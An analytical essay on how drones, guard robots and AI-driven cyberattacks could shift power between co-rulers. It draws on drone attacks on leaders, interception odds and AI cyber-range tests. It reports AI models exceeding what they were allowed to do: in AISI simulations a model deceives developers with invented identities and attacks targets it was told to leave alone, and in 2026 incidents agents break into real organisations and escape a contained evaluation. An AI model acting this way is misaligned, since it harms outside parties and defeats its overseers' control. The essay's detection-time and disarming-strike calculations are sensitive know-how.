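The historical success rate may be a poor guide to a co-ruler's chances. Many attackers were individuals with a pistol in a crowd, whereas a co-ruler knows his colleague's timetable and may have armed men in the same building. The count also leaves out plots that the police stopped before an attack, so the rate for all plots would be lower. Attacks with bombs killed the leader much less often than attacks with guns, which matters because the armed drones sent against leaders have carried explosives.

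### Drones against leaders

On 4 August 2018, explosives went off near Nicolás Maduro, then Venezuela's president, as he spoke at a military parade in Caracas. His government said that two drones had carried them, and that jammers threw one off course into an apartment building while the other blew up before it reached him. The blasts injured seven soldiers but not Maduro, and live television showed rows of troops breaking ranks and running. Some firefighters at first blamed a gas explosion in an apartment. People who said they had helped organize the attack later gave CNN video of their preparations, so the drones were probably real, but only the government said that jammers had diverted one.

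The attack in Baghdad on 7 November 2021 came closer. Three drones flew at the home of Iraq's prime minister, Mustafa al-Kadhimi, in the fortified Green Zone. The interior ministry said that guards shot down two of them. The third hit the house and wounded several guards, but Kadhimi had only light injuries and appeared on television within hours to call for calm. Nobody claimed responsibility, but suspicion fell on militias with ties to Iran, whose parties had done badly in an election the month before. If they were responsible, this is the closest recorded case to a drone attack between parts of the same state, because several of those militias belonged to Iraq's official security forces.

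In two later cases, the leader's absence mattered more than any defense against the drones. In May 2023 two drones exploded above the Kremlin. Russia accused Ukraine of trying to kill Vladimir Putin, Ukraine denied it, and Putin wasn't there. In October 2024 a drone from Lebanon hit the private home of Benjamin Netanyahu, the Israeli prime minister, while he and his wife were away.

None of these four attacks killed its presumed target. That is consistent with the old base rate of 24 percent, at which four failures in a row would happen about a third of the time. If each attack had the 70 percent chance of success that a co-ruler needs, four failures would happen less than once in a hundred times. But it is doubtful that all four attackers expected to kill anyone, and none had a colleague's access to the target.

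Ground robots have a shorter record. The best-known case is the killing of Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, a leading figure in Iran's nuclear program, in November 2020. He was traveling with armed guards when someone operating a machine gun from a great distance shot him dead. The New York Times reported in 2021 that Israeli agents had set up the weapon and that AI helped to aim it. The attackers did not have to expose a gunman, but Fakhrizadeh was on an open road, and the attack took long preparation by people inside Iran.

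### The drones over Madagascar's president

Colonel Michaël Randrianirina took power in Madagascar in October 2025 and governs with a small group of fellow officers. In early April 2026, prosecutors charged 13 people, including a general, over an alleged plot to kill him. According to the prosecutor's account in Africanews' *Madagascar* (2026), Colonel Patrick Rakotomamonjy helped design the operation. Randrianirina's government had dismissed Rakotomamonjy from a senior post at the presidency in January. Investigators found WhatsApp messages between the suspects, as well as weapons and large sums of money in their homes.

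Drones appeared about ten days after the arrests. *Yüksek teknolojili suikast girişimi! Darbe sonrası cumhurbaşkanı hedefte*, in the Turkish newspaper Star, dates the first flight to the night of 12 to 13 April. The presidency's communications director, Harry Laurent Rahajason, said that five drones with heat-sensing cameras had flown over the president's residence to help an assassin locate him. He said the residence's anti-drone system had detected and disrupted them, according to *Assassination attempt foiled against President of Madagascar* (The Independent, Uganda, 2026).

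Rahajason called the drone swarm an assassination attempt, but his own description fits surveillance better. TASS's *Drone swarm batted away at Madagascar presidential palace* reports that he conceded these were not attack drones and suggested that foreign powers might be trying to intimidate the president. His evidence was a video one of the guards had filmed.

The next drone followed the president's car on Thursday 2 July, and two more did so the following evening. Radio France Internationale, carried in allAfrica's *Madagascar* (2026), reported that the guards opened fire and missed because the drones were too high. Kunda (2026), in *Madagascar claims president survived '3rd assassination attempt' on Friday*, reports a presidential statement that the guards had "shot down" the drones and also that the drones had escaped. Randrianirina got home safely. According to allAfrica, he then said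 that the army had received a jammer from Russia that morning, but that it was not enough and he would buy more equipment.

If these accounts are broadly true, the president's house had working protection in April, while his car had only his guards' guns in July. A ruler can fortify a building once, but he has to take his defenses with him each time he leaves it. The July flights also suggest that watching a ruler is much easier than hitting him. Someone found his car on two consecutive evenings and got away both times, and learning the route is a good part of the work of an assassination.

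The official story is open to doubt, as it was with the plot in Burkina Faso. Mandimbisoa R. (2026) points out in *Ivandry : le cortège présidentiel suivi par des drones* that the government has announced several assassination attempts and jailed supporters of the old regime over them, but has never published proof. The alleged plotters never acted. A week earlier, former president Marc Ravalomanana had called the government's talk of destabilization pure invention.

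The presidency has not said who flew the drones. After about a year in office, Randrianirina told a church service that some of his close collaborators in high posts were preparing a coup, but he named nobody, allAfrica reported. He also said that four soldiers in his close guard had fallen ill. The Malagasy press asked whether the five officers who lead the country were still on good terms and why he had dismissed no one, according to another allAfrica report. Seeing a drone overhead would not have helped him answer these questions, because a colleague, a foreign service or a curious journalist could have launched it.

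### The fear in the Kremlin

In early May 2026 several news organizations published the contents of a report by the intelligence service of an unnamed European Union country. The fullest version is *Vladimir Putin fears an assassination attempt and a coup* (2026) by Important Stories, a Russian investigative outlet based in Riga, which printed the text. According to the report, the Kremlin had worried since early March about leaks and about a plot against Putin, who particularly feared that members of the Russian elite would use drones to kill him.

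The text describes precautions by the Federal Protective Service, which guards Russia's top officials. Its officers search visitors to the presidential administration twice. They patrol the Moscow River with orders to respond to drones, and parts of the city periodically lose their communications networks. Cooks, photographers and bodyguards may not carry phones with internet access near Putin or use public transport, and their homes have surveillance systems. Putin and his family have stopped going to their usual residences near Moscow and at Valdai. He spends weeks at a time in renovated bunkers while state media show prerecorded footage.

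Putin's precautions have reduced his contact with his own government. In the Financial Times' *Vladimir Putin hunkers down for fear of assassination*, people who know him say he meets military officials daily, while officials whose work is unrelated to the war typically see him only once every few weeks or months. He has made few trips this year, compared with at least 17 in 2025. The analyst Tatiana Stanovaya told the paper that the gap between what he will deal with and what others expect of him is widening. An officer of the FSB, the domestic security service, told Important Stories that his unit now struggles to get wiretaps approved in ordinary criminal cases because the equipment is being used to monitor the government.

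A ruler who hides from drones in this way depends more on the few people who still see him, especially his guards. He may also weaken one of his best defenses against a coup, which is to appear before the country and prove that he is still in charge. Recordings can be shown even when a ruler is dead or a prisoner, so once people are used to them, a real appearance will prove less.

The claim about the elite and its drones remains unconfirmed. The accounts in Important Stories, CNN and the Financial Times all draw on the same leak, so most of the detail comes from one source. Important Stories could confirm some of it. A former FSB officer had told it a month earlier that the Federal Protective Service was behind Moscow's internet shutdowns, and several sources agreed that Putin had become more afraid of a plot. The Financial Times had its own sources who know Putin, but they traced his fears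 to attacks by foreign states, not colleagues, namely Ukraine's drone attack on Russian airfields and the American seizure of Maduro.

The report also links Sergei Shoigu, the former defense minister, to the risk of a coup. The CNN journalist Paton Walsh, in *Unsettled Kremlin tightens security around Putin amid assassinations and coup fears*, notes that the report offers no evidence for this. He adds that European agencies have a motive to suggest paranoia in Moscow, and that publishing such a report would be odd if a coup were coming, since it would warn the Kremlin.

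Russia specialists disagree about the rest. In DW's *How real is a coup threat against Russia's president?* (2026), Mark Galeotti suspects a psychological operation to spread fear among the elite, while Ekaterina Schulmann thinks Putin's concern for his safety is genuine. *Rising tensions within Russia's ruling elite* (2026), from the Warsaw research institute OSW, treats the tighter security as credible but a coup by Shoigu as highly improbable, because Russian counterintelligence would probably have found the plot before foreign services heard of it. OSW openly hopes the regime will erode, which makes its skepticism about a coup more persuasive.

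One episode in the leaked text is relevant to co-rulers whether or not anyone was plotting. A car bomb killed Lieutenant General Fanil Sarvarov in Moscow in December 2025, most likely the work of Ukraine. Three days later, Russia's security chiefs met Putin and blamed each other. Valery Gerasimov, the head of the general staff, wanted protection for his officers, but the head of the National Guard said he could not spare his men for the defense ministry. Putin settled the dispute by assigning the Federal Protective Service to guard ten senior generals. Until then, Gerasimov had been the only top commander it guarded. The generals are now safer from Ukraine, but their guards answer to an agency whose first job is to protect Putin.

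### What states have managed

States can put far more resources into an attack than a minister could, so the best state operations give a rough upper limit on what a minister's physical strike could achieve.

Ukraine's Spiderweb operation showed that distance gives a target little protection once the attacker is inside the country. On 1 June 2025, after about eighteen months of preparation, Ukraine's security service launched 117 drones from trucks it had brought close to Russian air bases. It claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated about 20, perhaps half of them beyond repair. Russia's air defenses expected attackers from far away and had little time to react. But parked bombers, unlike a ruler, can't take shelter. The operation also left the Russian command intact, and within a week Russia had fired hundreds of drones and missiles at Ukraine.

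In the early hours of 13 June 2025, Israel targeted and killed Mohammad Bagheri, the head of Iran's armed forces, Hossein Salami, the commander of the Revolutionary Guards, and several other senior officers. Ali Khamenei, the supreme leader, named successors to both men the same day, and Iran fired its first large salvo of ballistic missiles that evening. Israel killed another replacement, Ali Shadmani, four days after he took over Iran's wartime headquarters. The New York Times later reported that Israel had located Iranian leaders partly through their bodyguards' phones, which makes the Kremlin's ban on smartphones seem more reasonable.

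On 3 January 2026 American forces raided Caracas, seized Maduro and flew him to New York. The same day, Venezuela's supreme court told the vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, to take over, and she took the oath two days later. Most ministers and generals kept their posts.

Eight weeks later, on 28 February, American and Israeli strikes killed Khamenei in Tehran. Iran fired back at Israel within hours, faster than it had in June 2025, probably because it had spent the months between preparing for the loss of its leaders. A three-man council took over his duties the next day, and senior clerics chose his son Mojtaba to succeed him a little over a week later.

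Even states sometimes fail to kill the leaders they target. In September 2025, Israel bombed a building in Qatar where Hamas leaders were meeting. According to Hamas, the strike killed several lower-ranking members but none of the leaders it was aimed at.

A state with good intelligence and an air force can reach a very well guarded man, and his government will usually have someone else giving orders within a day. Iran survived such a delay, but Israel and the United States were attacking from abroad and had no troops waiting to occupy the ministries. A co-ruler who kills his colleague is already in the capital. If the dead man's forces take eighteen hours to respond, the killer could use that time to take over their bases, so a similar delay might be fatal to a minister's faction.

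### What stops a drone

In *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (2022), the political scientist Antonio Calcara and colleagues dispute the idea that drones have given the offense a general advantage. They describe air warfare as a contest between hiding and finding. Aircraft survive by avoiding detection, and air-defense crews survive by keeping their radars and launchers hidden until they fire. Skill and a good mix of equipment matter more than any single weapon. They argue that drones are vulnerable to air defenses and jamming and need help from other forces to be effective.

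Calcara and colleagues test this on the wars in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh, where drones had seemed decisive. Much of the drones' success came against defenders with old or badly run equipment. For co-rulers of equal means, the argument favors the defense, because a ruler who buys drones gains little against another with competent crews and modern sensors.

Their cases end before the full-scale war in Ukraine. Russia and Ukraine now build millions of small attack drones a year, whereas many of the drones in the earlier wars were large and fairly scarce. Some of the new drones receive commands through a thin cable that unrolls behind them, and others can follow a target after losing contact with the pilot. Jamming, the defense that the authorities credited in Caracas and Madagascar, has less effect on both kinds.

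Defenders have adapted too. Ukraine shoots down Russian long-range drones, which cost perhaps $20,000 to $50,000 each, with small interceptor drones that cost a few thousand dollars. A Patriot missile can do the same job but costs about $4 million. Calcara and colleagues' basic view that each side keeps adjusting to the other has held up better than any particular judgement about which side is ahead.

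Published interception rates are high. Israel said it stopped about 99 percent of the roughly 1,000 drones that Iran launched in June 2025. Ukraine's air force reported stopping more than three-quarters of Russia's long-range drones over most of 2025. But defenders compile these figures and have reason to inflate them, and many of the Russian drones were cheap decoys. The drones also flew for hours over hundreds of kilometers, so several defenses could try to stop each one.

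A defense that stops nearly every drone can still let one through. If it stops each drone independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of n drones arrives is 1 − pⁿ.

| Drones sent | Defense stops 80% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| 50 | over 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.39 |

A drone that reaches a ruler's house may still fail to kill him, as Baghdad showed. Suppose each drone that gets through has a 0.25 chance of killing him, a figure loosely based on the attackers Jones and Olken studied. Against a defense that stops 80 percent of drones, each drone sent has a 0.05 chance of killing him, and a rival needs 24 to reach the 0.7 chance of success that makes a strike worthwhile. Against a defense that stops 99 percent, he needs 481. A minister could probably hide preparations for launching 24 drones, but hardly for 481.

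Both numbers are based on the target staying where he is while the drones arrive. If he reaches a shelter after the first explosion, the remaining drones may be wasted. The numbers are also based on each drone succeeding or failing independently, but a jammer tends to stop either every drone of one type or none of them.

Cost is less of a problem for a ruler than for an army, because he has one compound to protect and a few million dollars is little to a man with a ministry's budget. Time is the harder limit, because a drone flying at 100 kilometers an hour covers two kilometers in 72 seconds, and few people in one capital live much further apart than that. Ukraine's crews can track an incoming drone for an hour, while a minister's crew would have about a minute to notice it, decide that it is hostile and fire.

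Jamming is also risky among co-rulers. A ruler who jams radio signals around his residence may cut the links to his own machine guards. He may also disable his colleagues' guards, which they could easily mistake for the start of a strike.

### After the ruler is dead

On 26 October 1979 Kim Jae-gyu, the head of South Korea's intelligence agency, shot President Park Chung-hee over dinner in a compound that belonged to the agency. Kim did not have to get past any guards, because his own men controlled the building and killed most of Park's bodyguards. He had arranged for the army's chief of staff to be nearby, and the two drove to army headquarters. Generals and ministers there worked out that Kim had fired, and soldiers arrested him within hours. He was hanged in May 1980. The prime minister became acting president after the shooting. General Chun Doo-hwan, who ran the investigation into the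 killing, took control of the army in December 1979 and later became president.

Kim achieved everything a drone could have achieved for him, yet he gained command of nobody outside his own agency. *Do Assassinations Change History?*, an NBER paper by Jones and Olken, finds that a country is 13 percentage points more likely to move toward democracy in the year after an autocrat's assassination than after a failed attempt. That is a bad outcome for a co-ruler who wanted the dead man's power. However, the average mixes insiders with lone gunmen who had no plan to govern, so it may understate what a well-prepared colleague could gain.

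An attacker who kills a ruler may do better than Kim if the ruler's machines then stop, but probably not if they take orders from a successor, as the armed forces did in Caracas and Tehran.

Suppose a strike has a 90 percent chance of killing a colleague, and the striker needs a 70 percent chance of overall success. He must then believe that, once his colleague is dead, he has at least a 78 percent chance of getting control of the forces or stopping them. If he thinks that chance is only 50 percent, his overall chance of success is 45 percent, and better drones can't raise it above 50 percent.

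## Whether a cyberattack can disarm a rival before it is noticed

A ruler who kills a fellow ruler still has to deal with the victim's drones and guard robots. Hacking might let the attacker switch them off or take control of them beforehand.

Davidson and colleagues argue that to disarm a rival by cyberattack, a ruler needs either a large lead in cyber skill, which would let him find a separate flaw in each kind of machine, or flaws that most of the targets share.

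### Disabling machines and commanding them

An attacker can disable a drone just by stopping something it needs, such as its software or radio link, but to command it he has to send orders that it accepts as genuine and keep the owner from retaking control. The security scholar Rebecca Slayton argues in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017) that precise physical effects can be very costly to achieve with cyberweapons, and that attackers have succeeded partly because their goals are usually simpler.

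Capturing a rival's machines helps an attacker more than disabling them. Suppose two rulers have 100 drones each, and their chances of winning follow Polborn and Polborn's formula with α at 2. To reach the 0.7 chance that makes a strike worthwhile, the attacker must disable 35 of the other ruler's drones or capture 21. Capturing a drone is probably more than twice as hard as switching it off, so disabling looks like the better use of effort. Davidson and colleagues also note that hacking might keep other forces from intervening even if the plotter never gains control of them.

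The best-known cyberattack to open a surprise invasion only disabled equipment. About an hour before Russian troops entered Ukraine on 24 February 2022, it knocked out tens of thousands of satellite modems across Europe, including some that Ukraine's military used. Western governments later blamed Russia. Ukrainian forces had other communication links and kept fighting. Lohn thinks Russia's preference for conventional weapons in that war lends some support to the view that cyberattacks help attackers less than people had believed.

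A short outage can be decisive if armed drones are already on their way, and within a single capital they may need only a minute or two to reach the target. But the hack and the strike must both succeed. If the hack works with probability 0.8 and the drones then kill the target with probability 0.8, the plan succeeds with probability 0.64, which is too low.

An intruder could also mislead the commanders instead of attacking the machines. Davidson and colleagues imagine officers who break into the AI system that advises most of an army and use it to tell everyone at once that their coup has broad support and is already over. The coup plotters Singh describes wanted the radio station for the same purpose. Stuxnet, the software that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant until experts discovered it in 2010, replayed normal readings to the operators while the machines failed. A ruler's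 screen could likewise show all the drones ready for action when they are not.

### What AI has done to test networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practicing attacks. In one range, The Last Ones, an attacker must complete 32 steps to take over a company's network. AISI estimates this would take people 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 a model from the company Anthropic became the first to complete the range. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports results from May, including the first solution of Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial equipment.

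Both ranges were easy targets in important respects. The networks were small, nobody defended them, and the model started with access to them and faced no penalty for setting off alarms.

AISI then built Zero Energy, a better protected network with no deliberately planted way in. Experts took five months to design, build and secure it, according to Fakti's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) announced that the two OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never solved it. The run counts come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

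| Range | Model | Solved | Who defended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | Nobody |
| The Last Ones, May | Newer Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 | Nobody |
| The Last Ones, May | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | Nobody |
| Cooling Tower, May | Newer Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | Nobody |
| Zero Energy, December | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | Automatic software only |
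| Zero Energy, December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | Automatic software only |

Protective software ran on Zero Energy's computers, but no security team, human or AI, responded to what it found. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists further limits of the test. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' built-in protections. A setup error also let the models reach internal services that AISI had meant to block at the start, though the models still had no passwords.

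Results from tests on real products are more mixed. The security company Irregular worked with OpenAI to test GPT-6 Astra on current software and hardware. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither solved any in the hardest group. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI reports that in its own investigation, Astra combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to turn an ordinary user's access into full control. The two companies may mean different things by "hardened", so a ruler can't rely on a supplier's use of the word alone.

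On long attacks with many stages, Irregular found that Astra succeeded 59 percent of the time on average, up from 27 percent for Sol. That rate would not be good enough for a striker with a single attempt. But a hacker may get more than one, because a failed intrusion that nobody notices does him little harm, whereas a drone that explodes in the wrong room reveals the plot. Two independent attempts would raise his chance of success to 83 percent.

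A disarming cyberattack depends a good deal on staying hidden, and that skill hardly improved in Irregular's tests. On shorter tasks, average success rose from 94 percent for Sol to 100 percent for Astra in attacking networks, from 85 to 100 percent in finding and exploiting flaws, and from 51 to 52 percent in evading detection.

### Attacks nobody asked for

A ruler who uses such a model also has to worry about what else it will attack. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a routine cyber test that models took in a world simulated by other language models. With its cyber safeguards switched off, Astra completed an attack on software outside the test in 29.2 percent of runs, reaching the software through its suppliers. The figure was 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5.

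Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) describes how Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. Astra often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. After AISI rewrote the instructions to allow only listed targets, Astra still occasionally carried out supply chain attacks.

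These rates measure what the model tried to do more than what it could achieve, because the simulation determined whether each step worked. Astra may also have behaved differently after noticing signs that it was in a simulation, which AISI considers the main limitation. Even so, a ruler who aimed such a model at one colleague might find that it had attacked through a supplier the whole coalition uses, which could alarm everyone at once or damage his own machines.

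### How long an intruder has to stay hidden

Most of a cyberattack takes place before anything stops working. An intruder may spend days gaining access and then disable a whole force in a minute, so the target may have no time left to decide what to do once its drones stop responding. The target's best chance is to detect the intruder while he is still gaining access. GPT-6.2 Astra's median time to solve the cybersecurity test Zero Energy was 15.4 hours, and GPT-6 Astra's was 42.6 hours. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes.

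Mandiant, a security firm that Google owns, reported that the intrusions it investigated in 2024 went unnoticed for a median of 11 days. If the chance of discovery is the same in every hour and defenders discover half of all intrusions within *m* hours, an intruder who needs *t* hours finishes unnoticed with probability 0.5 raised to the power *t*/*m*.

| Half of intrusions discovered within | Attack takes 5.3 hours | 15.4 hours | 42.6 hours |
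|---|---|---|---|
| 11 days | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| 3 days | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.66 |
| 1 day | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.29 |
| 8 hours | 0.63 | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| 1 hour | 0.03 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 |

If discovery ruins the plot and an undiscovered hack always wins, the attacker needs at least a 0.7 chance of staying undiscovered. A ruler whose staff usually notice an intrusion within a day is then safe from the median GPT-6.2 Astra attack but not from the fastest one. If they usually notice within eight hours, he is safe from both. A ruler whose staff take as long to notice as Mandiant's typical client has almost no protection.

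Real attacks may be noisier or more careful than the ones AISI timed. A model trying to avoid detection would probably work more slowly, giving the target more time. Zero Energy can't show how much more, because nobody was trying to detect the attacks. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

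The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2018 that Pentagon testers had found serious cyber weaknesses in nearly all the weapon systems under development that they examined between 2012 and 2017. Two testers got into one system within an hour and had full control of it within a day. Testers forced another system to restart, which put it out of action for a while, and its operators did not suspect an attack because unexplained crashes were normal. A ruler whose drones often malfunction would have the same trouble telling the start of a strike from another malfunction.

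### Four real intrusions in 2026

AI agents broke into real organizations several times in 2026, mostly during tests that went further than intended. The dates of the public reports give only upper limits on how long detection took, because the reports usually came some time after the intrusions were discovered.

| Target | When the agents were active | Someone knew by | Longest possible delay |
|---|---|---|---|
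| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 16 July | 5 days |
| Outsiders contacted during AISI's tests | 25–28 July | 28 July | 3 days |
| Three organizations, during Anthropic's tests | From April | 30 July | About 4 months |
| Australia's Medicare statistics portal | June | Late September | About 4 months |

Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed its breach three days after the attack ended. OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). METR, a research organization, investigated and counted about 700 agents among the attackers (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, August 2026). An attack by so many agents may be easier to notice than one by a single careful intruder.

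AISI had a similar failure while running seven models through 122 attempts on two cyber ranges. Some of the models began acting against real people and organizations. According to the institute's report, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, there were 19 such instances from 25 to 28 July, none of them successful. According to Mobile Europe, the security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July. So an institute that studies what these models can do may have taken three days to notice that some of them were attacking outsiders.

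The other two cases took longer to reach the public. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had got into the systems of three organizations in tests that went back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026). In the Medicare case, an OpenAI agent accessed both public and non-public files, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese confirmed the intrusion in the week before 29 September. The portal's operators could have known much earlier, so the four months may reflect slow disclosure more than slow detection.

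Even taking three days to notice an attack would be too slow for a ruler, since all but the slowest attacks in AISI's test would usually finish in that time. On the other hand, none of the victims on the list had reason to expect an attack from that attacker, while a minister who distrusts four colleagues knows roughly where to look. The list leaves out intrusions that nobody has noticed yet.

### Repairing flaws before someone uses them

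AI also helps defenders, who must find a flaw before they can repair it. The American defense research agency DARPA ended a two-year contest in August 2025 in which AI systems searched large programs for flaws that the organizers had planted. The finalists found 54 of them and repaired 43, taking about 45 minutes per repair on average. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. Those systems were much weaker than the models of late 2026.

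Writing a fix for a flaw takes less time than checking that it breaks nothing and installing it on every drone, and a ruler may not want his guards out of service during the checks and installation. Haigh advises organizations to deal with flaws within hours instead of days, and to take old systems offline if nobody can repair or monitor them.

AI companies have also tried to give defenders a head start. Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview from general release and first gave it to companies that run important software, such as Apple and Google, so they could find flaws in their own systems. OpenAI's safeguards are meant to stop the public from using Astra against hardened targets. These measures help co-rulers only if they all get access on the same terms. If the security chief signs the contract with the AI company and decides who else in the government may use the unrestricted model,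 he has the large lead in skill required to disarm the others by hacking.

Restrictions on AI models can also hold back the victim of a cyberattack. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that Hugging Face ran into the guardrails of American models when it tried to analyze the July attack, so it instead used GLM 5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download. A ruler would want such a model running on his own computers before an attack.

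### Isolation and backups

An attacker can't easily hack a machine he can't reach, so one defense is to disconnect the guards from outside networks. Keeping them disconnected is difficult. A faulty router gave the models in Zero Energy more access than AISI intended. A misconfiguration left Anthropic's test environment open to the internet, and OpenAI's agents broke out of an internal evaluation meant to contain them. All three failures happened within a year at organizations that specialize in the subject.

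A guard that accepts no remote orders can't be called to another building. As a compromise, a ruler could isolate the guards at the residence and leave the patrol drones connected. An attacker could then disable the patrols but would still have to get past the guards.

Backups are probably more useful to a ministry than to a minister under attack, because restoring systems can take days. In June 2017 the shipping company Maersk lost nearly its whole network to NotPetya, destructive software that spread from a Ukrainian accounting program. Maersk rebuilt about 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in ten days. This was possible partly because a power cut in Ghana had taken one copy of a crucial database offline, and that was the only copy to survive. According to Engadget, some online services of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions were down for days in 2026 after an AI-powered hack. A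 ruler who needs ten days to restore his forces will have lost by then unless his colleagues have fought for him.

Machines that fall back on simple standing orders when they lose contact would help the defending ruler more. A guard robot that keeps a door shut for an hour after its network fails gives his staff time to restart the other machines. The same rule would make the guard harder to stop if the ruler himself were the attacker.

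### Skill, organization and how long a lead lasts

Slayton rejects the claim that cyberspace generally favors the offense. She thinks the balance can be judged only between particular opponents, by comparing what each gains from an operation with what it costs them. The costs depend mainly on how well an organization manages complicated technology, and she attributes much of the attackers' success to poor management by defenders. By her estimate, Stuxnet probably cost the attackers much more than it cost Iran. But each side valued what was at stake at perhaps a hundred times its costs, so cost is unlikely to have determined what either side did. It would matter even less to two rulers who fear for their lives.

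AI may weaken part of this argument. Stuxnet needed a large team with rare skills, but the median GPT-6.2 Astra run against Zero Energy cost $168. If attacking skill is that cheap, a badly run ministry can buy it as easily as a well-run one. Good defense still depends on people who install patches promptly, retire old equipment and practice for emergencies, although AI could take over some of that work. So among co-rulers with equal budgets, the ruler with the most disciplined staff might be safer without being any better at attack.

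Lohn finds no single answer to whether AI will favor attack or defense in cyber conflict. He lists nine possible advantages for each side and considers how AI could change each one, but calls his assessments preliminary. Some of these advantages don't apply well to co-rulers. For example, he lists as defensive advantages that defenders outnumber attackers and that attackers are illegitimate, but a conflict between co-rulers may have one attacker and one defender, both of whom hold office. Other points apply well, such as that attacks take time, that defenders can observe their own networks, and that attackers choose when to strike.

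The size of a lead matters as well as who has it. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, while GPT-6 Astra, which is only a few months newer, always did. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of the cyber tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take a human expert, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and newer models have beaten that trend. A ruler whose software is one generation behind could therefore be defenseless against a particular attack, even if both sides had spent similar amounts.

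Such a lead would probably not last. In 2025, models that anyone can download were 6 to 10 months behind the best ones at cyber tasks. AISI has since measured smaller gaps, though it warns that such models may not match the most recent jumps. It also thinks downloadable models could reach abilities comparable to Astra's in 2027. The leading ruler would have perhaps a year to use his advantage, during which other rulers could repair the weaknesses that the new tools can find.

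### Whether the machines share flaws

Davidson and colleagues warn that armies might come to share flaws, but they do not measure whether armies share them now. Hurried design could produce shared flaws by accident, they write, and AI could also insert them on purpose. Such sabotage would be most likely if inspectors examined the weapons closely but paid less attention to the AI that designed them.

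A compromise of widely used civilian software can reach thousands of organizations. In 2020 intruders whom the United States identified as Russian intelligence hid malicious code in an update to network software from the company SolarWinds. As many as 18,000 customers installed it, and nobody raised the alarm for about nine months. The intruders exploited their access at only nine federal agencies and about a hundred companies, presumably because each further step took work and risked discovery. AI would reduce the work, but it might not reduce the risk of discovery as much, if Irregular's finding of no improvement in evasion is a guide.

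Many military drones also share a manufacturer or software. Both Russia and Ukraine have flown large numbers of drones made by the Chinese company DJI, and many other small drones use the same few free autopilot programs. But large armies also operate many kinds of older equipment, which limits how much any one flaw could disable. A ruling coalition in a small country is less likely to have that variety. It might buy its guard robots in a single order from one foreign company, and a ruler who insisted on a different supplier would have to explain why to his colleagues.

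Rulers can find out more than outside researchers can about the software their machines run on, because they can ask each supplier which programs it reuses and who made them. But an attacker could use a full list of every ruler's software to find places to attack, so each ruler would want to see the others' answers and keep his own private.

### An attack from down the corridor

In some ways, Zero Energy is a better model of an attack by one co-ruler on another than of a foreign attack on a company. AISI regards the models' head start as a defect in the test, but a co-ruler may well have one in real life, because his ministry shares a network with his colleague's and his staff have legitimate accounts on it. It is less clear what he would gain from it. The models in that test took control of office computers, and drones that check each order against a separate key would not obey someone just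 because he controlled the network.

AISI has also not yet published a test in which a model as good as the attacker defends the network. Between co-rulers of equal means, the two models would normally be evenly matched, and either could win. The defender would know the network better and could watch it constantly, but he would have to protect it without locking out his own side, while the attacker would need only one way in.

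A ruler who detects an intruder may not know which colleague sent him. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the Hugging Face attack to establish that the attackers were its own agents, even though it had access to their records. A minister with four colleagues, whose guards have just stopped responding, would not have the attacker's records and would have much less time. If he strikes back at the wrong colleague, he makes another enemy and leaves the attacker untouched.

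## Whether short decision time pushes rulers to strike first

A ruler whose guards have stopped responding may not know whether a colleague is attacking or a router has failed, and finding out takes time. The uncertainty does little harm if he can wait for the answer and still defend himself. Otherwise, he has to decide whether to strike without knowing if he is under attack.

In the earlier example of a ten-minute strike, the target had three minutes left and needed four to confirm the alarm and respond. A ruler in that situation can act on the unconfirmed warning, let machines respond without him, or wait and accept that he may lose everything. Use-it-or-lose-it pressure pushes him to act, and it comes as much from the weakness of his own position as from the strength of the other ruler's. Global Zero's *At Munich Security Conference, World Leaders Experience Nuclear Crisis in VR* describes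 the same pressure with America's land-based missiles. An enemy knows where the silos are, so a president who sees an attack coming has a reason to launch before it arrives.

### How likely a warning has to be

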